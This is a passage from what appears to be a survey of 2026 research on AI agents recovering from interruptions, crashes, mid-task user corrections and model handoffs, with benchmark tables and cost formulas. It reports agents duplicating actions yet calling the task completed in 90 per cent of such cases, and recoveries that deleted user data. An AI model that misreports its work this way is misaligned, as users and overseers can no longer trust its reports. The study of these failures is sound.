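The new run has the goal only because the program supplied the request again. It starts by repeating a search that the first run had already done, rather than continuing from where that run stopped. It also loses any decision that wasn't reflected in the files.

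Whether an agent has kept its place in a task is easiest to score when the steps have a fixed order, because several next steps may be reasonable on an open-ended task. *IHBench* (2026), a test of voice agents, uses workflows in which the agent must, for example, check a caller's identity before it processes a request. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that few interruption benchmarks check the state of the task afterwards. It recommends that reports of recovery state what the disruption was, what the agent had to restore and how the experimenters checked that it had done so.

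Researchers have studied repeated actions most closely. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), Li tested nine models on simulated services such as billing and email, and made some requests fail in ways that left the outcome unclear. A hidden ledger recorded every effect. Li counts a task as successful if the right effects stand at the end, and as successful *exactly once* if, in addition, no effect occurred more often than it should have. If the agent charges twice and later refunds the extra charge, the task meets only the first standard.

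When a request had gone through and only the confirmation was missing, the strongest models, told to do everything exactly once, checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5 per cent of episodes. When the original request was still in transit, the check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56 per cent. Li proves that checking alone can't solve this, because a delayed request looks the same as a lost one until it takes effect. An agent that always retries a lost request will therefore also retry a delayed one if the delay is long enough. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise and ignore a repeated request. When every action accepted such a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent. The agents' own reports are not a reliable way to detect duplicates, because in 90 per cent of the episodes with a duplicate they reported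 the task as completed.

Agents can damage finished work in other ways besides repeating it. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents in AppWorld, a benchmark in which they write code to operate simulated everyday apps. The paper estimates that when an agent's code failed after some of its changes had taken effect, the recovery was harmful in 24.6 per cent of cases. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something, and the rest deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A search for repeated calls found only 41 per cent of the harm.

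An agent that repeats no actions may still have failed to recover. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) reports an experiment that removed a set of safeguards, including the program's lasting record of its actions. The system still repeated nothing in 300 trials, but it recovered in only 200 of them, compared with all 300 when the record was in place.

### ContinuityBench

*ContinuityBench* (2026) converts ordinary agent benchmarks into tests of interruption. It first runs each task without a break as a baseline. It then stops the agent at controlled points and resumes the same half-finished task from the live environment, so whatever the agent had changed stays changed. The original benchmark's checker scores the result. The resumed agent gets one of three amounts of history:

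- h0: no earlier context
- h1: a structured summary
- h2: the summary and the full history of actions

The tasks come from AppWorld, tau-bench (simulated customer service) and TerminalBench (command-line tasks). With GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, two models from late 2025, the average success rate fell from 41.7 per cent without interruption to 28.0 per cent with it, a drop of about a third.

Using the live environment is a good choice because an agent that starts again has to make sense of its own half-finished work. However, the checker measures only completion, the last row of the table above, so a resumed agent with no history may pass by working out from the files what remains to be done.

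It is also unclear how much of the fall the stop itself caused. None of the three levels restores the exact context the agent had before, and even h2 contains a summary that the uninterrupted agent never had. The benchmark therefore measures the combined effect of stopping an agent and changing what it reads. A fourth condition, in which the program pauses and then supplies the original context, would separate the two effects, and success there should match the baseline.

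*ContinuityBench* reports three kinds of failure in the traces (the step-by-step records of the runs), which it calls conversational frame drift, recovery churn and over-steering from richer context. Going by the names, an agent with frame drift loses track of the conversation and its role in it, an agent in recovery churn keeps trying to re-establish its position without making progress, and an agent that over-steers is pulled off course by the extra history. Over-steering would fit the finding that h1 beat h2 in 11 of 18 settings. A success rate can't distinguish these failures from one another or from a task that was too hard.

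A different benchmark, also called *ContinuityBench* (Pandey, 2026), tests what happens when a program switches to another model provider after a failure.

### Restarting, resuming and rolling back

A program whose agent has hit an error doesn't have to continue from that point. Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026), in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, compared four ways to recover:

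- Restart: begin again from the user's first message and reset the tools.
- Resume: keep the conversation and the tools' current state, and add an error notice.
- Grounded resume: do the same, but include in the notice the actual state of the tools involved.
- Rollback: return the conversation and the tools to the start of the interrupted turn, meaning the work on the user's latest message.

The main study used 30 tasks in which Qwen3 30B handled a series of user requests, such as looking up zip codes for a road trip and starting the car. Each run had one temporary failure, either in a model call (a rate limit or a garbled reply) or in a tool call (an error or a timeout). Early failures occurred on the second call of that type, and late ones about 70 per cent of the way through. After each turn, an automatic checker compared the tools' state with the correct state.

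Panigrahy and colleagues rank the methods by energy per successful goal, which is the total energy of all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of correct runs. After a late tool error, for instance, resuming used 1,208 joules per run and succeeded in 24 of 30 runs, or 1,510 joules per success. Rollback used more energy per run (1,295 joules) but less per success (1,439 joules) because it succeeded in 27 of 30 runs. The table shows correct runs out of 60, then kilojoules per success.

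| Failure | Restart | Resume | Grounded resume | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, model call | 56; 1.29 | 47; 1.70 | 48; 1.61 | 46; 1.38 |
| Early, tool call | 56; 1.35 | 44; 1.69 | 50; 1.59 | 52; 1.31 |
| Late, model call | 56; 1.86 | 56; 1.29 | 54; 1.41 | 52; 1.52 |
| Late, tool call | 56; 1.82 | 48; 1.51 | 52; 1.56 | 54; 1.45 |

After early failures, restarting succeeded in 112 of 120 runs and resuming in 91, and restarting used 22 per cent less energy per success. After late failures, restarting still succeeded slightly more often, in 112 runs to 104, but resuming used 24 per cent less energy per success. Rollback used the least energy per success after both early and late tool failures, though its margins over restarting after early failures and resuming after late ones were within the variation between tasks.

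There were fewer independent trials than these counts imply. Restarting succeeded on 28 of 30 tasks under every kind of failure, early and late. The main study ran at a temperature of zero, so a restarted agent received the original prompt and presumably did much the same thing each time. Panigrahy and colleagues account for this by resampling whole tasks, and estimate a saving of between 9 and 35 per cent for early failures and between 10 and 36 per cent for late ones. Restarting after early failures also succeeded more often than resuming at a higher temperature and with three other models. With Mistral Small 3.2, however, resuming was cheaper after early tool failures.

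The method with no continuity completed the most tasks, but two features of the experiment favoured it. The experimenters could reset the tools, whereas some real actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. They also used only the 58 tasks, out of 198, that the model had already solved three times in a row. If a model usually fails at a task, starting again may discard its only promising attempt.

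It is less clear why resuming did so badly after early failures, when the agent still had its whole conversation. Panigrahy and colleagues cite experiments in which small models became more likely to repeat a call after seeing it fail. The error notice may therefore do harm, but their study doesn't isolate its effect. A history of failure also doesn't hurt every model equally. *Recovery-Bench* starts agents from the environments and action histories of failed runs. GPT-5 had done comparatively poorly from a clean start but improved significantly in this setting.

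### When restarting is cheaper

The reversal between early and late failures follows from a short calculation. Let S be the energy spent before the failure and E the energy of doing the whole task again. A run that restarts uses S + E in total. The work still to do should take about E − S, so a run that resumes should use about E in total. Let Δ be whatever it uses beyond that. If restarting succeeds with probability r and resuming with probability k, restarting is cheaper per success when

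(S + E) / r < (E + Δ) / k,

which rearranges to

S < (r/k − 1)E + (r/k)Δ.

The left side is the energy that restarting wastes. On the right, the first term is the benefit of succeeding more often, and the second is the benefit of avoiding the extra energy that resuming uses. If both methods succeed equally often, the condition simplifies to S < Δ.

After an early tool error, runs that restarted used 1,267 joules on average and runs that resumed used 1,248. If 250 joules were used before the failure, which is within the 160 to 270 measured for early failures, then E is 1,017 and Δ is 231. Restarted runs succeeded 28 times out of 30 and resumed runs 22 times out of 30, so r/k is about 1.27. The right side is then 277 + 294, or about 570 joules. That is more than the 250 joules used before the failure, so restarting uses less energy per successful run.

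For a late tool error, the averages were 1,711 and 1,208 joules. With 700 joules already spent (S), E is 1,011 and Δ is 197. Resuming succeeded 24 times in 30, so r/k is about 1.17 and the right side is about 400 joules. S is larger than that, so resuming uses less energy. The result reversed mainly because S nearly tripled, though the right side also fell somewhat.

Panigrahy and colleagues compute Δ as the energy left over after subtracting their estimate of the unfinished work, so with the measured values filled in, the condition must agree with the measured ranking. The formula therefore does not explain why resuming uses more energy, but it does show a developer which quantities to estimate before choosing a method. On 28 further tasks, a rule that used only the type of failure and the number of calls already made needed 7.6 per cent less energy per success than always resuming. It chose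 rollback in 98 of 111 cases and was not clearly better than always rolling back.

### Keeping or clearing the cache

Panigrahy and colleagues ran every recovery method twice, once with the prefix cache kept and once with it cleared. Keeping the cache reduced the number of prompt tokens the server had to process afresh by 86 per cent, but reduced the energy used in recovery by only 8 per cent. The energy saving was small because recovery also used energy for generating replies, running tools and waiting, and because the prompts were fairly short, at no more than 7,333 tokens. In separate tests of single calls with about 32,000 tokens, a call that used the cache needed a tenth of the energy of one that didn't.

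Those percentages measure cost, so the success counts are better evidence of what the agent remembers. Rollback succeeded in 204 of 240 runs with the cache kept and in 210 with it cleared, so there is no sign that the cache held a memory that the prompt lacked. The small difference probably comes from rounding.

Restarting the agent but keeping the cache separates stored computation from usable history even more clearly. The server may still hold cached values for the abandoned conversation, but the restarted agent can't read its old work from them. The comparison doesn't rule out other hidden state, such as private reasoning that a provider stores and returns, because clearing the prefix cache wouldn't remove it.

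### How the program decides

In these experiments the program could always restore the conversation, but in longer runs that can be difficult. In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), agents tried to improve on published machine-learning research in runs of 12 to 24 hours. Rate limits, network failures, crashes and spending limits interrupted the runs, and the experimenters had to devise a different way to resume each of three agent programs.

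The researchers' own program, RG-Agent, saved the full transcript after every turn. On resumption, it rebuilt the sequence of messages and told the model to continue. If a crash during a tool call had left the transcript ending with a call that had no result, the program deleted that call to avoid confusing the model. As a result, if the command had already taken effect, perhaps by starting a training job, the resumed agent had no record of having attempted it.

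The resume function in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was unreliable at the time, so Garikaparthi and colleagues pasted the old transcript into the prompt of a new session, cutting it to 140,000 characters if it was longer. An agent resumed this way could lose decisions because they were in the part that was cut. The later *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a resume command that restores the conversation, the choice of model and any active goal, among other things.

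OpenAI's Codex program is a real example of the silent restart. After repeated internal failures, it could open a new thread without reporting an error, and that thread had none of the old context. Garikaparthi and colleagues watched the program's event log for this. If a failed turn was followed by a thread with a different identifier, they shut Codex down at once and resumed the original thread. Without that check, they could have concluded that the model had forgotten its earlier work, when the new thread had never contained it.

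They also resumed the best RG-Agent run on each task with another 12 hours and $10. Most of these runs made no further progress and spent the extra time on retries. This suggests that a larger budget wouldn't have helped, but we can learn little about continuity from it, because no matched control ran for the same total time without a break.

Other programs differ in how much they restore and how much they leave the agent to work out. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), a supervisor deliberately restarts Codex in a new conversation. It keeps the agent's files and the state of the game the agent is playing, and asks the agent to work out from them how far it had got. The program in *MindForge* (2026) instead rebuilds everything. It repeats the recorded tool calls in a fresh copy of the environment, without calling the model, and then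 gives the model its old conversation at the first unfinished turn.

Replaying calls can cause its own problems. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a project in which an attempt to resume restarted agents that had already finished, because the workflow tool could reuse only the unbroken series of unchanged calls at the start. *SecondChance* (2026), an error-recovery benchmark, notes that a replayed command may give a different result if it depends on the network. Its program therefore restores a saved state and checks it, for example by comparing database values, before letting the model act.

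The most direct evidence that the program matters comes from *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), which removed one feature of the program at a time. In all 72 matched pairs, the agent that could resume an interrupted call recovered from a temporary break, and the agent that couldn't failed to recover. Removing storage that outlives the process had the same all-or-nothing effect when the process lost its state. These results are nearly true by definition, since an agent can't resume a call if the program has no way to do so. They still matter when comparing models, because a score of zero caused by the program isn't evidence about the model's ability. *SecondChance* handles a similar case sensibly. If the server rejects the restored history before the model has acted, the benchmark counts the run as not recovered but reports it separately from runs in which the model had a chance to act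 and failed.

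## Returning to a task after a new request

An agent resuming after a crash has the same task as before and only has to work out where it stopped. After a new message from the user, it also has to work out whether the message inserts a request (an insertion) or changes the instruction (an update), which affects what it should do with the work it has already done.

Suppose a user wants to know how much longer it takes to walk than to drive from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent opens a map site, enters the two places and notes the driving time. The user then sends a message, either asking how long the drive is from Randyland, a local art museum, to the airport, or saying that they will set out from Randyland. In both cases, the agent next types "Randyland" into the From field.

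After the airport question, the agent should put the original two places back in the form and look up only the walking time, since the driving time it noted earlier is still valid. After the change of starting point, it should leave Randyland where it is and look up both times, because the earlier driving time is for the old route. An agent that doesn't restore the form in the first version, or that keeps the old driving time in the second, will compare times for two different journeys.

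Some messages, such as "How long would it take from Randyland?", could be either a passing question or a correction, and a sensible agent might ask which. A test should therefore use messages with only one reasonable reading, or accept a clarifying question as a good response. Voice agents face a similar problem with the word "stop", which may mean "stop talking" or "cancel the booking". *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* points out that silencing an agent doesn't necessarily stop an action already under way.

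### Changing the task halfway through

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built a benchmark of updates called InterruptBench, and the change of starting point above is one of its cases. They began with 165 web tasks on sites such as a shop, a forum and a map. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a flawed version of the request and a later message that put it right. There are three kinds of message:

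- An addition supplies a missing detail.
- A revision corrects a wrong detail.
- A retraction removes an unnecessary condition.

The experimenters first ran the agent on the flawed request to the end and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60 per cent of those actions, inserted the message and let the agent continue. Whatever the agent had typed or opened before the message stayed as it was. An automatic checker then compared the outcome with the corrected request.

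The main measure is a success curve:

SR(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[τᵢ ≤ k]

N is the number of tasks, and τᵢ is the number of actions the agent took after the message before it succeeded at task i. SR(k) is therefore the share of tasks that the agent completed within k actions of the message. For Opus 4.5 with additions, the curve reached about 50 per cent at ten actions and 55 per cent at thirty. The other models' curves also flattened at around ten actions, so agents that adapted to the message did so quickly, and more actions rarely helped the rest.

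The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed with the message and then without it, worked out from the study's counts.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55; 13 | 54; 2 | 52; 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44; 13 | 41; 4 | 39; 26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38; 8 | 37; 5 | 38; 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30; 12 | 26; 2 | 30; 16 |
| Qwen3 (version unclear) | 27; 8 | 26; 1 | 28; 20 |
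| Mistral Large 3 | 22; 8 | 18; 2 | 19; 13 |

The Qwen row needs a warning. The study's text names the model as Qwen3-Coder-480B, but its tables name Qwen3-235B, which is a different model.

Zou and colleagues also sort the tasks into four groups by comparing each interrupted run with its counterpart. With Opus 4.5 and additions, 21 tasks succeeded both ways, 70 succeeded only with the message, one succeeded only without it, and 73 failed both ways. (The captions for revisions and retractions swap the two mixed groups, but the counts fit the reported success rates only under the main text's definitions.)

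On the 21 tasks that Opus completed both with and without the message, it took about two fewer actions with it. This suggests that Opus built on its earlier work, since a fresh start would have added several actions. The message increased token use most on failed tasks. On the 99 tasks that Haiku failed both ways, it produced about 2,600 more tokens per task with the message. The study's text reports that Haiku took 6.67 extra actions on the tasks it completed only with the message, but in the table that figure belongs to the three tasks it completed only without the message. On the tasks it completed only with the message, Haiku took 2.31 fewer actions.

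The map task shows that an agent can receive an update and still fail to apply it to the environment. In one run, the new starting point was in the agent's context, but the agent left the old one in the From field and reported the times for the old route.

### The missing control

The run without the message is an odd baseline, because the agent works on the flawed request while the checker marks it against the corrected one. When the message is a revision, an agent that does exactly what the user first asked will nearly always fail. The 52-point gap for Opus therefore measures how much the correction helps, not how much is lost by sending it late.

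To measure the harm, the experimenters would need a third run that gets the corrected request from the start. Let U be the success rate of that run, I the rate with the late message, and B the rate without it. Then

I − B = the value of the message,

U − I = the cost of its late arrival.

The delay lowered Opus's score on the revision tasks by about 6 points if it would have completed 60 per cent of them with the right request from the start, and by 36 points if it would have completed 90 per cent. The published results are compatible with either. Zou and colleagues conclude that handling interruptions remains a bottleneck, but scores could also be low because the web tasks are hard.

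The problem is most obvious when Zou and colleagues split the correction across several messages. Opus completed 5 per cent of tasks with no interruption, 21 per cent with one, 36 per cent with two and 42 per cent with three. Each message delivered another piece of the request, so the increase doesn't show that interruptions help the agent. They also describe DeepSeek's decline after the third message as a sign that later updates interfere with earlier ones, but the decline was from 21.21 to 20.61 per cent, or one task out of 165.

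The retraction results have another weakness. Zou and colleagues required every message to change the right answer, yet Opus completed 30 per cent of the retraction tasks without the message. Perhaps the extra condition often made no difference, or the agent ignored it, or the checker was too lenient.

Retractions also produced the most cases in which an agent succeeded without the message but failed with it. Mistral failed 10 of the 21 tasks it had completed without the message, and Opus failed 6 of 50. The interruption may have caused these failures, or they may be chance differences between two runs. Only repeated runs without a message would show how common such differences are.

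Zou and colleagues also varied when the message arrived. They report that large models did better with later messages, while small models did worse. Opus's score rose from 47 per cent when the message came at the 20 per cent point to 57 per cent when it came at the 80 per cent point, which fits the idea that Opus reuses its progress. However, three of Haiku's rows in their table of these results are identical to DeepSeek's, and one of Mistral's is identical to Qwen's. This looks like a copying error, so the claim about small models is doubtful.

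### Interrupting a model while it reasons

In an ordinary agent loop, a user's message waits until the current model call has finished. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) interrupted models during a call, partway through their reasoning on mathematics and programming problems. They let a model reason to the end once, cut the text at a point between 10 and 90 per cent of its length, inserted an interruption, and let the model continue. The main experiments used fairly small open-weight models, because commercial interfaces don't let an experimenter edit the model's reasoning.

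Some of the interruptions were hard stops, which ended the model's reasoning and required it to answer. Accuracy was mostly higher when the stop came later. But after an early stop on a hard problem, the answer could be ten times its normal length because the model kept reasoning inside it, often in code comments when the task was programming. Wu and colleagues call this *reasoning leakage*. Because of it, stopping a model's reasoning may not save much computation.

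Wu and colleagues also interrupted models with requests to hurry. On easy problems, the models usually shortened their reasoning without losing accuracy. On hard ones, some stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, which the researchers call *panic*. They count a run as panic if the model uses less than 1 per cent of its remaining context before it stops reasoning. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, GPT-OSS 20B panicked in 30.5 per cent of trials when the request came at the 30 per cent point, and in 4.6 per cent when it came at the 90 per cent point. In one trial, the model had already worked out that 115 of 210 lottery draws win a prize and that one of those wins the grand prize. After the request to hurry, it gave the chance that a winning draw wins the grand prize as 1/105 instead of 1/115.

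Wu and colleagues' experiment on updates has a control that InterruptBench lacks, the model's accuracy on the original problem. They altered details of a problem and later inserted a correction that restored the original. The altered problem and the correction together amount to the original problem, so the two accuracies can be compared. Accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent when the correction came late. They also ran the altered problems with no correction and marked them against the original answers, much as InterruptBench does. They used this run only to check whether the models were reciting memorised answers, and the scores, which were close to zero, show that they weren't.

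Wu and colleagues attribute roughly 80 per cent of the errors after an update to *self-doubt*, in which the model questions the correction and continues with the old problem. A classifier based on GPT-5 labelled the errors and agreed with the researchers on 88 per cent of 50 samples. Self-doubt was more common in mathematics than in programming, and GPT-OSS showed little of it.

Part of the self-doubt probably arises because the experimenters placed the corrections in the middle of the model's own reasoning, where user text doesn't normally appear, though the standing instructions did warn that this might happen. When they added a few sentences in the model's voice, falsely claiming that it had verified the update, the loss disappeared on the two easier mathematics sets and shrank on harder problems. Sending the correction as an ordinary user message also worked better than inserting it into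 the reasoning without those sentences. These models can therefore revise a task more reliably than the main result suggests, at least when the revision comes in a familiar form.

With the added sentences, revising usually took less reasoning than starting again. On the programming problems, GPT-OSS 20B never used more than 110 per cent of its normal reasoning, even when the correction came 90 per cent of the way through. Starting again at that point would have brought the total to 190 per cent.

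The larger GPT-OSS 120B also showed all three failures. It panicked more often than the 20B version, in 52.8 per cent of trials against 30.7 per cent, but leaked less reasoning. Wu and colleagues also tested the more recent GPT-5.4-Mini. Because they couldn't edit its hidden reasoning, they switched that off and had the model reason in its visible answer. All three failures appeared again, but the model is much weaker when it works this way, so the result is poor evidence about its normal reasoning. Neither this study nor InterruptBench tested the leading models of autumn 2026, so the reported failure rates may be out of date.

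### Going back after a question

*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests five commercial voice agents, including the September 2026 versions of GPT Live 1.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live. In one part of the test, a simulated user interrupts the agent while it reads out a five-item report. The user either asks it to pause and comes back later, or asks a question about the report. In both cases, the agent has instructions to resume reading.

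On average, the agents resumed in 74 per cent of cases after a pause and in 49 per cent after a question. Every agent answered the question, so a test that scored only the answer would have missed the failures to resume. He et al. suggest that a pause signals more clearly that the user wants the rest of the report. That seems right, because the user's return after a pause is a cue to continue, and an agent that has answered a question gets no such cue. The lower rate after a question may therefore be due as much to the missing cue as to the extra task.

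An agent can also resume a task but leave items out, so He and colleagues count omissions separately. They count an item as omitted if the agent delivered it neither before the interruption nor after resuming. Each percentage below comes from only 20 cases.

| Agent | Resumed after a pause | Resumed after a question | Items omitted, pause | Items omitted, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Live 1.0 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 7 |
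| Grok Voice 3.0 | 95 | 55 | 6 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 90 | 70 | 43 | 66 |
| Realtime 1.5 | 80 | 30 | 8 | 61 |
| Realtime 2 | 5 | 0 | 78 | 80 |

Together, the two scores show that the agents fail in different ways. Realtime 2 never resumed after a question and omitted 80 per cent of the items, so the question must have come after about one item in five. Gemini failed to resume in 30 per cent of cases. If it had completed every report it resumed, it would have omitted about 0.3 × 80 = 24 per cent of the items. It omitted 66 per cent, so the resumed reports lacked about (66 − 24) / 0.7 = 60 per cent of their items. Gemini therefore usually goes back to the report but leaves out most of what remains. Grok failed to resume in 45 per cent of cases, which predicts omissions of 36 per cent, and it omitted 40 per cent, so its main problem is that it often doesn't go back to the report.

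This rough estimate assumes that the question came at the same place for every agent and that an agent that failed to resume delivered nothing more. The second assumption can be false, because He and colleagues count a full restart as a failure to resume, and a restart may deliver every item.

One likely reason for the omissions is that an agent generates speech faster than the user hears it. When the user interrupts, the program discards the audio it hasn't played. If the agent treats everything it generated as delivered, it will skip items the user never heard. This is the reverse of the crash in which an action takes effect but the transcript doesn't record it.

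A bad agent can do well on any one of these scores. An agent that drops the report as soon as the user speaks can still answer every question, and one that ignores the question and reads on never loses its place. An agent that restarts the report after every interruption omits nothing, but the user hears the same items twice. A useful test therefore has to score separately whether the agent answers the question, whether it returns to the report, and whether it resumes at the right place. A single pass mark for all three would catch these agents, but it wouldn't show a developer which fault to fix.

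### Changing one request among several

The same argument applies to updates, because an update usually leaves part of the task unchanged. In another part of *Joi-Bench-Task*, the user makes five requests and then, while the tools are still running, asks for one result first, withdraws a request, or adds a sixth. He et al. score whether the agent makes the change and, separately, whether it reports every result that is still due. They also run the same five requests with no change as a matched control.

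On average, the agents reported every result in 80 per cent of cases without a change, 68 per cent after a change of priority, 74 per cent after a withdrawal and 59 per cent after an addition. An addition is harder partly because the agent must report six results instead of five. If an agent reports all five results with probability p, and each result is independent of the others, it should report all six after an addition with probability p^(6/5) and the remaining four after a withdrawal with probability p^(4/5). Applied to each agent, this predicts an average of 77 per cent after an addition and 84 per cent after a withdrawal. Both observed figures are lower, so the change itself also seems to make complete reports less likely.

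Again, a model could succeed at making the change or at keeping the rest of the task without doing both. Gemini reported the added result in every case, but the full set in only half. When the user withdrew a request, GPT Live reported everything still due in 90 per cent of cases, but left out the result the user no longer wanted in only 40 per cent.

GPT Live's results are the best evidence here that insertions and updates need separate tests. It was by far the best agent at returning to a report after a question and the worst at dropping a withdrawn request. Realtime 1.5 showed nearly the opposite pattern. It made the requested change in 90 to 100 per cent of cases and reported all the remaining results in 75 to 80 per cent, but it returned to its report after a question only 30 per cent of the time. Someone who tested only one of these situations could easily recommend the wrong agent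 for the other.

### Moving the task forward and recovering well

*IHBench* includes six kinds of interruption, among them a topic switch, which is an insertion, and a correction, which is an update. The other four are a relevant remark, an impatient request to skip ahead, an objection, and a murmur such as "mm-hm", after which the agent should just finish its sentence. The interruptions come while the agent is speaking and is partway through a stage of its workflow, so starting the next stage isn't enough.

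The benchmark gives each reply two scores. For task progress, a judge model compares the reply with one from GPT-4o Audio and picks the one that better achieves the next goal. For recovery quality, the reply has to meet two to four criteria that suit the kind of interruption. After a topic switch, for example, the agent should address the new subject and then return to the old one without mixing them up.

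The two scores rank the 27 tested configurations differently. GPT Realtime 2 had the highest score on task progress, winning 73 per cent of its comparisons, but passed only 62 per cent of the recovery checks. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning enabled had the highest recovery score, 70 per cent, and won 59 per cent of its comparisons. The oddest result came from Qwen3-Omni, an open-weight model that won only 30 per cent of its comparisons but passed 68 per cent of the recovery checks. The margins of error are about four points, so Qwen3-Omni's six-point lead over GPT Realtime 2 on recovery may be noise, but its 43-point deficit on task progress is too large to be.

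These results depend on the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, and the researchers scored every reply again with a second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, to check it. The two judges ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.99 for task progress and 0.95 for recovery. The researchers also compared GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts with those of human raters using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa between the judge and the human raters was 0.45 to 0.51 for task progress and 0.41 to 0.44 for recovery, compared with 0.43 and 0.40 between two human raters.

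So the judge is about as reliable as one more human rater. But the human raters didn't agree very well, so any single verdict may be wrong. The rankings are more reliable, since the human and automated rankings matched exactly on recovery and differed on task progress only in the order of two neighbouring models. But that one swap lowered the correlation to 0.90, which implies that the comparison with human raters covered only five models.

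*IHBench* also reports that task progress becomes harder as a conversation grows longer, because 24 of 26 configurations had lower win rates against GPT-4o Audio at later turns. The win rates don't establish this, because GPT-4o Audio faced the same long conversations. They show only that those 24 configurations did worse relative to GPT-4o Audio at later turns. All the models might have got worse, or GPT-4o Audio might have held up unusually well.

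The benchmark judges only the agent's next reply, so an agent could pass and then lose its place two turns later.

### Resuming from a new position

*Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies interruptions in which the agent's own position changes. The agent moves through simulated indoor scenes with a list of tasks, such as getting food from the refrigerator and then fetching a book. While it is getting the food, it receives a more urgent request to organise the cabinets. The agent should finish getting the food, organise the cabinets and then fetch the book.

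If A is the original list of m tasks and the inserted list B comes after task k, the right order is

A[1:k] → B → A[k+1:m].

Liu and colleagues also test repeated insertions and nested ones, in which a third list C interrupts B and the agent must finish C, return to B, and then return to A. The benchmark contains 80,417 sequences, most of them for training. It separately scores whether the agent completes the inserted task, returns to the original list, and completes the whole sequence. Liu and colleagues find that recovery varies with the kind of interruption, and that overall success can hide differences between these stages.

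In this setting, the agent resumes at the right point if it starts the next unfinished task, and it doesn't have to return to where it was standing. After it finishes with the cabinets, it may be in another room with a different view, and its old route to the book may be useless. It has no reason to go back to the refrigerator before looking for the book.

The benchmark also doesn't require the agent to remember which task comes next. Insertions take effect only between tasks, and when an inserted task is complete, the program gives the agent the next instruction from the original list again. The agent still has to find the book from its new position.

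## Whether continuity belongs to the agent or to its notes

Suppose the agent working on a.py stops after its edit, and the program gives the transcript to a different model. The new model reads that b.py is exempt, runs the tests and reports success. It can't have remembered the earlier work, because it took no part in it. So if the first agent had finished the job in the same way, that wouldn't have shown that it remembered anything either.

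This is the substitution argument, and it has four steps:

1. A different model, B, receives the same record and the same files as the interrupted agent, A.
2. B continues as well as A does.
3. B has no access to anything that A kept outside the record and the files.
4. So A's success is no evidence that A kept anything else.

The argument doesn't rule out that A kept something that made no difference to the task. It also doesn't show that B needed the record, because B might have managed with the files alone.

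The second step is the hardest to check, because models differ in ability. Let s(A) be the success rate of A when it continues its own run, s(A′) the rate of a fresh run of the same model with A's record, and s(B) the rate of the other model with that record. Then

s(A) − s(B) = [s(A) − s(A′)] + [s(A′) − s(B)].

Here s(A) − s(A′) measures how much A gained from whatever it kept outside the record, such as hidden reasoning, and s(A′) − s(B) measures the difference between the two models. If hidden reasoning added ten points to A's score and B is ten points better at the task, s(A) and s(B) will be equal, and anyone comparing them will wrongly conclude that the hidden reasoning made no difference. A fresh run of the same model is therefore the better substitute when testing whether a run retained anything outside the record. Substituting a different model tests whether that model can use the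 record.

### One model finishing another's conversation

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write all but the last reply of a conversation and another write the last. They tried every ordered pair of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. CoQA asks questions about a passage, and Multi-IF adds new instructions at each turn. To remove the difference in ability, they compared each pair's score with what the second model got when it had written the whole conversation itself.

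GPT-5-nano scored 0.689 on the last CoQA question after its own earlier answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the reference answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better when taking over after those same answers, scoring 0.730, but it scored 0.774 after its own. The handoff therefore did some harm, which comparing the two models on the same record would not show. DeepSeek had all the evidence it needed, because the passage was in the context throughout. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes stays consistent with the answers already in the transcript instead of checking them against the passage.

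On CoQA, 16 of the 72 switches had a statistically significant effect, nine of them positive and seven negative. On Multi-IF, 18 did, 16 of them positive. Chance alone would produce about four on each benchmark. Switching among the three GPT-5 models made almost no difference on CoQA. The Multi-IF gains are harder to interpret because a conversation succeeds only if it meets all the accumulated constraints, so a strong first model can raise the score through its own turns.

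### Taking over a half-finished repair

Coding tasks give a successor more to inherit. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, began with 75 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. A Qwen model worked on each task, and they saved its state after its first edit to the source code, after the first test result that followed, and after the first edit it made in response to a failure. Not every run reached the third point, so this produced 181 handoff points. At each one they froze the files and gave them to a successor with one of four records:

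- the repository only, with no history
- the raw trace of everything the first agent had done
- a summary in free prose
- structured notes with fixed fields, such as the changed files, the latest test result and what remained uncertain

The successors were Qwen (again), Gemma and Devstral, all open-weight models with 24 to 31 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, then the median number of agent events (model actions and tool results).

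| Successor | Repository only | Raw trace | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4; 99 | 52.5; 41 | 51.4; 53 | 50.8; 55 |
| Gemma | 42.5; 49 | 49.2; 21 | 44.2; 33 | 43.6; 39 |
| Devstral | 34.3; 175 | 49.2; 73 | 43.6; 123 | 44.8; 125 |

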